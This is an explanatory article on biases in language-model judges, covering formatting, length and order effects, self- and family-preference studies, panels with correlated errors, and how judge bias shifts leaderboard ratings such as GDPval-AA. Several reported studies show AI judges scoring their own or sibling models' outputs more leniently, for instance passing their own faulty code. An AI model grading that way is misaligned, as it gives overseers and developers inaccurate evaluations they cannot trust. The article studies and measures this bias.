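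The average can also hide preferences that cancel out. GPT-4o looks nearly neutral on formatting overall, but it preferred Markdown for factual questions (+0.40) and plain prose for creative writing (−0.45). Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for mathematics and factual questions, and had no net preference in creative writing. Each figure comes from only 20 judgments, but a team that grades one kind of document should still test the judge on that kind.

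In code, the equivalent of formatting is anything that doesn't affect what the program does. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) changed variable names and similar features and added misleading comments, and all 26 judges it tested were sensitive to such changes. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) told judges to write test cases before scoring the code, but the judges' biases persisted. Writing a test gives a judge another chance to think about what the code should do, but it doesn't show how the code behaves unless the test is run.

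### Longer answers and AlpacaEval's correction

The length scores need more caution than the formatting scores. Soumik's longer answers averaged 178 words, compared with 64 for the originals, and were supposed to add detail without new facts. But in 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter. Soumik treated whichever answer had more words as the longer one. This keeps the scores arithmetically correct, but those 16 pairs don't test padding as intended.

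Claude's score of −0.12 is also a difference of only six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that Claude prefers short answers. The results do show that Claude differs from Llama, which chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one.

Length can be a sign of quality. In another 25 pairs, Soumik compared a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges correctly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. A judge that simply favored longer answers would also pass this test, so the result is informative only alongside the results for the padded answers.

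Norman and colleagues found a much smaller length effect, below 0.011, among 21 judges on three established benchmarks. Padding written for an experiment may be a harsher test than the natural differences in length in those benchmarks, and the two studies' scores may be on different scales. A team can't predict from either figure how its own judge will rate, say, a ten-page memo that could have been three pages.

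Researchers were already correcting for length in 2024. AlpacaEval, an early leaderboard for chat models, had a judge compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and models could climb by writing more. Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate, which Soumik cites as an example of a correction made after the judging is done. In simplified form, it fits the equation

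log-odds of winning = difference in quality + length effect × difference in length

to the judge's verdicts. It then sets the difference in length to zero and recalculates the win rate. If a model is exactly as good as the baseline but its longer answers add 0.4 to the log-odds, its raw win rate is 60% and its corrected one is 50%.

Correcting for length adjusts averages, not individual verdicts, so a developer who reads through the model's wins will still find wins that went to padded answers. The correction can also take away credit that a model earned, if its answers were longer because they covered more. The length effect has to be estimated for the judge in use, because a correction estimated for Llama would make Claude's results worse.

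### Why the effect of order varies

Order seemed to matter very little in Soumik's main test, where all five judges had position scores of at most 0.04. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments two years earlier, Claude-v1 had usually picked whichever answer came first. Soumik suggests that better training explains the improvement.

The test itself probably explains some of the result. Soumik showed each judge two identical answers and allowed a tie. A judge that notices the answers are identical can simply call a tie, but it may still be influenced by order when two different answers are about equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* warns that forcing a judge to choose between two outputs can suggest a difference in quality where none exists. Order may then help decide the verdict.

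Soumik's results on MT-Bench, where the answers do differ, point the same way. One correction is Zheng and colleagues' rule of recording a tie unless the same answer wins in both orders. Assuming that the unswapped call gave the same verdicts as the uncorrected judge, the number of wins that disappear shows how often a swap undid a decision:

| Judge | Wins that became ties, out of 400 pairs | Of these, wins by the answer shown first |
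|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 53 | 30 |

When the order of the answers was swapped, the original winner no longer won in between 8% and 13% of pairs. The share was higher for GPT-4o, but nine of its swapped results are missing. If the judges had only been inconsistent, answers shown first and second would have lost wins at similar rates. For both Gemini models, more than four fifths of the lost wins had gone to the answer shown first, so these judges seem to favour the first answer when the choice is close.

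Other recent studies also find that the order of the answers still affects verdicts. In Norman and colleagues' tests, two judges in commercial use repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time but had a position bias above 0.10. *CodeJudgeBench* found that changing the order affected all 26 of its judges. Soumik cites a benchmark by Bellibatlu (2026) in which eight of nine judges tended to answer "A" regardless of the pair.

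A judge's position bias depends on the model and prompt, on whether the judge may declare a tie, and on how close the outputs are in quality, so a team can't assume that a published figure applies to its own comparison. The easiest test is to have the judge grade real pairs from that comparison in both orders, then count how many verdicts change and in which direction.

### Which corrections help

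Soumik compared eight corrections with an uncorrected judge, and gives the fullest results for four of them:

- showing the pair in both orders
- giving the judge a rubric with five criteria
- making it reason step by step before its verdict
- combining the rubric, the reasoning and both orders

The others include repeated votes from one model, a panel of different models and a reference answer.

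The table shows how many percentage points three of these corrections added to each judge's agreement with the reference verdicts. MT-Bench has human votes on ordinary chat answers, and the voters called 24% of the sampled pairs a tie. LLMBar has adversarial pairs, in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench: both orders | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: both orders | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
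|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

Showing both orders helped every judge on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar, largely because of how the benchmarks score ties. A verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie, which is often the right answer on MT-Bench but always wrong on LLMBar. A judge therefore loses credit on LLMBar whenever it was right in one order and wrong in the other. In practice, the loss depends on what a team does with ties. If a person reviews them, a changed verdict is a useful warning that the judge can't separate the two outputs, but a team that needs an automatic decision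 on every pair is left with some pairs undecided.

Asking for reasoning first was the safest choice, since it never lowered agreement on either benchmark. Most of the gains were small, and on MT-Bench only Claude's was statistically significant. The rubric alone did little on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 8 points. The combined correction brought Gemini 2.5 Flash to 71.0% agreement on MT-Bench, the highest figure in the study, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude reached 69.5%, which is within the margin of error, at about 15 times the price. A team should therefore try correcting a cheap judge before it pays for an expensive one. It should also repeat the test on its own work, because Norman and colleagues found that a judge's rank among the 21 could shift by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another.

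A correction can make a judge agree more with people overall but also make it less neutral. The combined correction raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, the largest gain there, but it also raised Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. Length scores rose from −0.12 to +0.14 for Claude and from −0.04 to +0.28 for GPT-4o. Reasoning alone reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both preferences remained strong. No correction reduced the preference for length in every judge.

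Soumik therefore recommends putting all answers into the same format before the judge sees them, or telling the judge to disregard formatting. Neither was among the eight corrections, so the study didn't measure how well they work. A common format is easy to apply to chat answers, but it would ruin a slide deck or a chart, where the client is paying partly for the design. For such work, a team could divide the grading as AA-Briefcase does, with one judge checking the extracted text and figures against the rubric and another seeing the file as the client will see it and grading only its presentation.

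## Whether judges favour their own outputs and model families

A neutral judge should also not favour any developer's models. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output higher than other judges rate it. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards the output of other models from the judge's own developer or model series.

A judge may often pick its own model's answers because they are better, so counting those picks doesn't measure whether it favours its own outputs or its model family. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers to doctors' questions above 99.4% of the competing answers. But the other judges also gave those answers the best average rank, so most of those wins may have been deserved.

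### Holding the answer fixed

The experiment comes from Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, who deal with this problem by keeping the answer the same and changing the judge. Several judges rank the same set of answers, with 1 as the best place. For each answer,

self-preference = average place from outside judges − place from its own model's judge

If the outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and its own judge ranks it second, the result is +3. An answer's quality does not by itself raise the result, because it improves both rankings.

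Practising US physicians had submitted the 620 questions through the OpenEvidence platform. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the answers anonymised and in random order. These rankings and the follow-up experiments produced 13,760 judgments in total.

The average places in this table follow from the published win rates and differences:

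| Model | Average place from its own judge | Average place from outside judges | Self-preference | Competing answers its own judge ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% |
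| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The Qwen judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, but still below most of the competing answers, so their win rates don't show this bias.

Claude Opus 5's figure probably understates its bias. Outside judges ranked its answers 2.0 on average, so its own judge could raise them by only about one place, and it raised them by 0.97. Once a judge ranks an answer first, any stronger preference for that answer doesn't show up in the ranking.

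Part of the 1.22 comes from the outside judges, because each one moves its own answer up and so moves the others down. If every judge raised its own answer by d places, the other seven would fall by an average of d/7, and the measure would be 8d/7. On that assumption, each judge raised its own answer by about 1.07 places.

On a rubric from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher than those judges did. A judge that is strict with everyone will also give its own model low marks, so comparing raw scores mixes self-preference with severity. Ranks avoid this problem because a judge can't place every answer low.

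The fixed-answer measure shows that a verdict depends on whether the judge's own model wrote the answer, but not which judges are right. Until a panel of physicians finishes its blinded review of the answers, it remains possible that some judges correctly identified merits in their own answers that the others missed.

### Removing the rubric and showing the names

The judges' rubric covered accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. These criteria might have rewarded each model's own style, so Ansari and colleagues had the judges rank the answers to 100 of the questions again without any criteria. Average self-preference was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. Seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the smallest bias under the rubric.

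For 200 questions, every answer was also labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Self-preference fell slightly when the names were shown, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce the bias in this test, and judges favoured their own answers even when they had only the text.

Names may matter more in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels can bias judges in both directions. Hiding the labels takes almost no effort, so a team should still do it.

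The bias also appeared in longer exchanges. The same models each played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Average self-preference stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend. As the consultations went on, Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations fell from first place overall to last, and the share of competitors it ranked below itself dropped from 72.6% to 29.9%. It still ranked its own conversations higher than outside judges did at every length.

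### Family preference

A company that avoids having a model grade itself may still use a sibling from the same model family as the judge. Judges in the medical study ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues warn that this average includes models judging their own answers, so it doesn't isolate family preference. But if sibling judges had shown no preference, the average would have been about 0.6. If both figures are simple averages over the same rankings, they imply that, compared with judges from other families, a sibling ranked an answer about 1.2 places higher and the model that wrote it ranked it about 1.4 places higher.

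*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family preference without self-preference, because no judge graded its own output. The experiment used four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments in total.

A natural way to measure family preference is to take the support a judge gives its own family and subtract the support it gives the others. (Support is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to a family, with ties counted as half.) This repeats the problem with win rates. The support that judge j gives family c has three parts:

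support = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

Here b is the family's general strength, and γ (gamma) is any extra support it gets from this judge. With four families, the natural measure is 4/3 × (b + γ), so a strong family's judge looks biased even if γ is zero. Comparing different judges' support for the same family removes b and leaves 4/3 × γ.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Corrected lift, in points | Naive measure, in points |
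|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen judge and the Yi judge each gave its own family 7.6 points more support than the other judges did. The naive measure made the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, but it had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the families, so it mostly measured which models were good.

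Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human judgments. Two annotators compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on 266, which is only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.48). Accounting for their verdicts barely changed the family effect, so quality as the annotators judged it doesn't explain the effect. However, they could have missed smaller differences in quality.

Answer order also strongly affected these judges' verdicts. When the two answers swapped places, the winner changed 55.4% of the time. Random inconsistency alone can't explain a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p, regardless of order, will pick different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The Gemma judge reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs, as one would expect from a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time and pays little attention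 to the content.

A reversed verdict counted as half a win for each side, so any family preference in those pairs disappeared from the results. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 overall. The larger figure comes from a selected group of pairs and judges, so it isn't a better estimate of the true effect, but the gap suggests that a judge's inconsistency can hide its favouritism.

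### Criteria that code can check

A medical answer leaves room for differences in taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether self-preference persists when each criterion has a definite answer, using two benchmarks that ordinary software can grade. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as using no commas, and LiveCodeBench runs tests on code. Twelve models acted as both writers and judges, marking each criterion as met or not met.

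Their measure compares two false-pass rates:

ratio = share of its own model's failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with its own model and with unrelated ones. Code supplies the true verdict, so this comparison doesn't depend on trusting the outside judges.

On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20.15 for GPT-5, 5.97 for gpt-oss-120B (an open-weight OpenAI model) and 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was about 1 for Gemma 3 27B and slightly below 1 for the largest Qwen judge, although the difference from 1 could be due to chance. The pattern was weaker on IFEval, where 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1 but only two were clearly above it.

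GPT-5 was 97% accurate on the coding criteria, so a team needs the two rates behind the ratio of 20 to know how much a comparison could shift. A judge that passes 10% of its own model's failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would have that ratio, and the difference is enough to put two close competitors in the wrong order. The ratio would be the same if the rates were 0.2% and 0.01%, but the difference would hardly matter.

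A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues sorted the outputs by how often all 12 judges graded them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was around 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, but 0 in the easiest. Difficulty may explain some of the bias, but not a ratio of 14 among outputs of similar difficulty.

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, has more subjective criteria, so the reference was the majority vote of five judges from different families. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points out of 100 higher than that vote did, and the smallest Gemma judge scored itself nearly 11 points higher. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those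 that describe a merit.

Specific criteria seem to help. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they checked one output against a list of criteria. Making the judge reason for longer didn't help. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at the low reasoning setting and 1.60 at the high setting, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Why a judge might favour familiar text

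A language model assigns a probability to each *token*, a short piece of text, given what came before. It writes by choosing likely tokens, so it can easily predict its own output. According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, judges give higher marks to text they can easily predict. That would explain why hiding model names does so little to reduce the bias, and also why judges favour their own family, since models from one developer often share training data and methods.

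Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to each answer. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability when the answer came from their own model family. Judges also tended to favour answers to which they assigned a higher probability than the rival answers. When the researchers added this difference in probability to a statistical model of the verdicts, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

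The 61% figure doesn't establish that familiarity causes that share of the bias. In this kind of statistical model, adding a variable can change a coefficient for technical reasons. Clear writing might also be both easier to predict and better, in which case the judge would be rewarding quality. And the probabilities covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. Awuni and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment that changes how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

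Pombal and colleagues found some evidence that familiarity doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own outputs. They compared a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that it found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable quarter, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though only 1.03 on HealthBench. They also asked judges to guess which outputs were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't.

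A judge may pass a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. A model that misreads a programming problem when it writes the code could misread it in the same way when it grades the code. It would then pass its own faulty code regardless of style, so removing familiar phrases from the code wouldn't change its verdict.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models describe 4,500 images and score each other's captions. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's severity and each writer's quality, all 12 models favoured their own captions. Some related models also favoured each other. The researchers suspect this comes from reused components and overlapping training data.

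### Judges that are fair, or harsher on themselves

Some studies have found little favouritism, or the reverse. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models respond badly to requests that put children at risk. Its three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the models tested. Failure rates calculated with each judge alone showed no strong tendency for a judge to favour its own family.

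However, a more sensitive analysis of 7,489 individual verdicts found that judges did favour their own model families. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's quality, the odds that a judge would call a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the response came from the judge's own family. A response with a 30% chance of being called unacceptable by a judge from another family would have about a 23% chance with a judge from its own.

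This leniency didn't change the overall ranking, because the differences between models were large. Failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. The final grade gave Opus 70% of the weight, which could have favoured the two Claude models under test, but Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low failure rate when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues removed it from the panel. The same leniency could easily change the order of two models a few points apart.

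Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found judges that seem to be biased against themselves. They looked for pairs of equally good answers to 100 everyday prompts. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. For each of 20 judges, they calculated

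bias = share of equal pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for an arbitrary answer by another model

Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%.

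But the baseline comes from the judge's verdicts on other pairs, and doesn't show how outside judges rate the same answers. If most judges rated Claude's answers slightly lower than the two scoring models did, Claude would look biased against itself just for agreeing with the majority. On the benchmarks that code can grade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was neutral in one case and favoured itself in the other. So its negative result here is weak evidence that Claude judges generally underrate their own answers.

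*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family's outputs. A Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.80 points higher than other judges did, and a Llama judge gave its family 2.63 points more, but a Qwen judge gave its family 2.78 points less. A family's bias on one task does not reliably predict its bias on another. The Qwen judge in Awuni and colleagues' experiment favoured its own family by 7.6 points, and Llama judges were harsher on their own outputs on HealthBench.

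### Whether stronger judges are fairer

Across the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges, neither the quality of a model's own answers nor its skill at telling good answers from bad predicted how neutral it was. They measured that skill by giving each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was much better than the other. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose correctly most often, on 87% of the pairs, yet it had the strongest self-preference of all 20 judges. An older DeepSeek model, V3-0324, chose correctly on 82% and was close to neutral.

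The other studies had similar results. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench and had the highest ratio, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, had the largest self-preference in the medical study. But a weak judge may look fair only because it picks almost at random, so these results don't show that capability makes judges more biased.

Changing the questions put to a judge can reduce its self-preference. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges compare each pair of outputs separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the output that won on most of the five was declared the winner. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

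### Outside judges and mixed panels

The most direct protection is a judge from a family that has no output in the comparison. A team choosing between agents built on Claude and GPT models could use a Gemini judge. This removes self-preference and preference for other models from the judge's own company. An outside judge would also suit the GDPval tasks, where OpenAI's grader agreed less with experts on OpenAI's own stronger models. Using one doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because it may still prefer one agent's style. Models from different companies can also be related, for example if one company trained its model on another's output.

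A public ranking that includes every major developer may have no suitable judge from outside the group being ranked. The usual solution is a *panel*, which combines the verdicts of several judges. This dilutes any one judge's preference without removing it. In the medical study, averaging all eight judges puts GPT-5.6 Sol just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, with average places of 4.30 and 4.39. If each answer's own judge is left out, Sonnet leads with 4.47 to Sol's 4.67. Sol's judge had only an eighth of the vote, but its bias was enough to reverse the close result.

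Panels also help less when the other members disagree. In a majority vote among five judges, a model's own judge decides the outcome whenever the other four split evenly. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five families reduced the ratio on GPT-5's coding outputs from 20.15 to 4.18, so the panel was still about four times as likely to pass a failed output from GPT-5 as one from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the panel's reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

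The choice of judges on a panel can change many individual results. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of judges from four model families with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome differed in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of this is favouritism, since replacing judges also changes how much the panel responds to the order of the candidates and other features.

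### Why nine judges can be worth two

The main statistical argument for panels is that independent mistakes tend to cancel. If nine judges are each right about two thirds of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority will be right far more often than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this by asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people.

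The judges often made the same mistakes. Kohli measured this with the average correlation between their errors, φ (phi), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. A standard formula then gives the number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because five were already equivalent to about 1.95 votes and no number of them could exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

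The panel was right on 72.0% of the items. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, it would have reached about 94%. Unanimous mistakes would also have been extremely rare, but when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

The best single judge scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel, and on two other sets of items the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But Kohli could identify the best judge only because human labels were available. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the first set, so the panel did better than a judge picked at random. That is still a reason for a team without labels to use a panel, though a team with labels might do better to find its best judge and pay only for that one.

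Adding judges from other model families to a panel dilutes self-preference, such as GPT judges favouring GPT answers, but it doesn't reduce these shared errors. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, LLM judges' ratings of how wordy a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

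A team comparing two agents can often avoid unequal favouritism by using judges from neither agent's model family. The same judges should grade both agents, because excluding a different judge for each would let differences in how strictly the judges grade affect the result. If no outside judges are available, the team can have a judge from each family grade the same saved outputs, then report each judge's results separately. If the winner changes with the judge's family, that suggests the comparison needs human labels.

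## What judge errors do to rankings and to systems tuned on the verdicts

In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave their own model family an average of 6.7 percentage points more support than outside judges did. Nobody would notice a difference of that size in a single comparison, but a public ranking adds up thousands of comparisons, many between nearly equal systems, and developers then tune their systems to rank well. A judge used this way needs the same error rates for every system, and those rates must not change once people start acting on the verdicts.

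### How verdicts become a ranking

Counting wins isn't enough to rank systems, because some of them face stronger opponents than others. The usual solution is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every system a strength, s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A program then finds the strengths under which the recorded verdicts are most probable. *Elo points* put these strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a system ten times as strong as another sits 400 points above it. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, counting each tie as half a win, then

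A's lead in Elo points = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating changes no prediction. Whoever publishes the ranking therefore has to set one system's rating to a chosen number.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. Each win rate implies a rating gap of about 70 points, so the rating model puts A 141 points above C and predicts that A will win 69% of their comparisons. But if the judge's preferences run in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, all three get the same rating even though the judge has a clear favourite in every pair.

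Two equally good agents should each win half of their comparisons, which is a gap of zero. If the judge favours one of them by 6.7 points, that agent wins 56.7%, and

400 × log10(0.567 / 0.433) ≈ 47

For comparison, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a ranking of agents by the quality of their finished work, had its top 15 entries between 1730 and 1866 points in late November 2026. Neighbours were between 1 and 39 points apart, and half of the gaps were 6 points or less or only slightly more. An extra 47 points would have lifted the sixth entry, at 1830, past the leader. (Awuni and colleagues measured the 6.7 points on older models and chat prompts, so this gives a sense of scale and isn't an estimate for this leaderboard.)

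The published margins of error, between 18 and 27 points either way, don't account for favouritism, because they reflect only chance variation in which comparisons took place and in their results.

### Random mistakes shrink gaps, favouritism moves systems

As with pass rates, mistakes that affect every system alike shrink the gaps in a ranking without changing the order. Suppose A is 200 points above B, so a perfect judge would prefer it 76% of the time. A second judge gives the opposite verdict a random fifth of the time, regardless of which systems it is comparing. With that judge, A wins 0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 24%, or about 66% of the time, and its lead shrinks to 112 points.

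Artificial Analysis now fits its ratings with *Crowd-BT*, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for this kind of mistake. In its standard form, the chance that the judge picks A is

ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

where p is the chance that a perfect judge would pick A, and η (eta) is the quality of the grader. With η at 0.8, the formula reproduces the example above, and running it backwards restores the 200 points. Artificial Analysis estimates η from past verdicts. When it introduced the method, scores shifted but the order of the models largely stayed the same, as one would expect from a correction that mainly stretches the scale.

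Crowd-BT can't remove favouritism, because it applies the same value of η to every system. If a judge adds the same amount to one system's log-odds in every comparison, that system's rating rises by a fixed number of points, and the verdicts look just as they would if the system were better. The affinity of 0.411 that Katoch and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 and its own family would add 71 points.

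### GDPval-AA, a ranking that runs on judges

GDPval-AA uses the 220 tasks that OpenAI published from GDPval, but not its human graders. It works like this:

1. A model attempts each task as an agent, with a computer environment and web search, in up to 250 turns. It submits files. In one task, for example, it has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor in the right place.
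2. Artificial Analysis pairs two models' submissions for the same task and labels them A and B at random. At first it balances the opponents each model faces. Later it favours pairs with similar ratings, because those comparisons add the most information.
3. One judge from a panel of three receives the task, the reference files and both submissions. It sees documents as text and as images, and decides which submission is better.
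4. A program turns the verdicts into ratings.

Pairing models of similar strength makes each verdict more informative, but judges are least reliable on these pairs, as GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench showed.

Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge in the first version, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The notes for Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), an interview with the firm's founders, also name Gemini 3 Pro and report that extensive testing found no self-preference, but they include no figures. Google's models were not among the top three in the early ratings, where GPT-5.2 was first with 1428 points and Claude Opus 4.5 second with 1399. That is mildly reassuring, but bias can also affect lower positions, and a judge that moved its own model from eighth to fifth could go unnoticed.

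On 16 June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a second version of GDPval-AA with a rotating panel of judges. The test then made up 20% of the firm's main index, more than any other. Its weight fell to 10% in version 4.3 of the index, and version 5 dropped it. Artificial Analysis gave no reason in the announcement for changing the judges, but for AA-Briefcase, its other ranking of finished work, it explains that a panel reduces bias towards submissions from a judge's own model or family. The same three models compare submissions in both rankings, so the same reason probably applies.

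### Judges that grade their own family

The current panel consists of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The published method has no rule against a judge comparing work from its own family, and Claude Opus 5 is itself ranked fifteenth. Hiding the models' names doesn't rule out self-preference, since Sol and Opus 5 both favoured their own anonymous answers in the medical experiment.

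The panel dilutes any such preference because each judge decides only about a third of the comparisons. If one judge in three favours its own family by 6.7 percentage points, a model from that family wins about 52.2% of its comparisons with equally good models. That raises its rating by 16 points, rather than the 47 it would gain if that judge decided every comparison. But 11 of the 14 gaps between adjacent models in the top 15 are smaller than 16 points.

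Family preferences also partly cancel when both models have a judge from their own family on the panel. A Claude judge may prefer Claude, and a GPT judge may prefer GPT. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the developer of Kimi have no judge on the panel, so family preference could only hurt their models. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Meta's Muse Wonder Full by 9 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 10. The three are statistically tied, given the margins of error, and a modest family preference would be enough to decide which ranks first.

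Artificial Analysis checked each judge for self-preference on a separate legal benchmark, which uses a different panel (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5). It found "minimal bias", again without publishing a figure. All three judges grade every criterion on that benchmark, but in GDPval-AA only one judge grades each comparison, so no other judge can outvote it. GDPval-AA also sends every comparison involving audio or video to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which makes Google's model the only judge of other Google models' work on those tasks. Publishing a separate ranking for each judge would show readers how much the choice of judge affects the results.

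### What happened to the human reference point

The June version also set human work at 1000 points so that readers could compare each model with a professional. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 1818. Taken literally, the 818-point gap means that the judges would prefer its work to a professional's more than 99% of the time.

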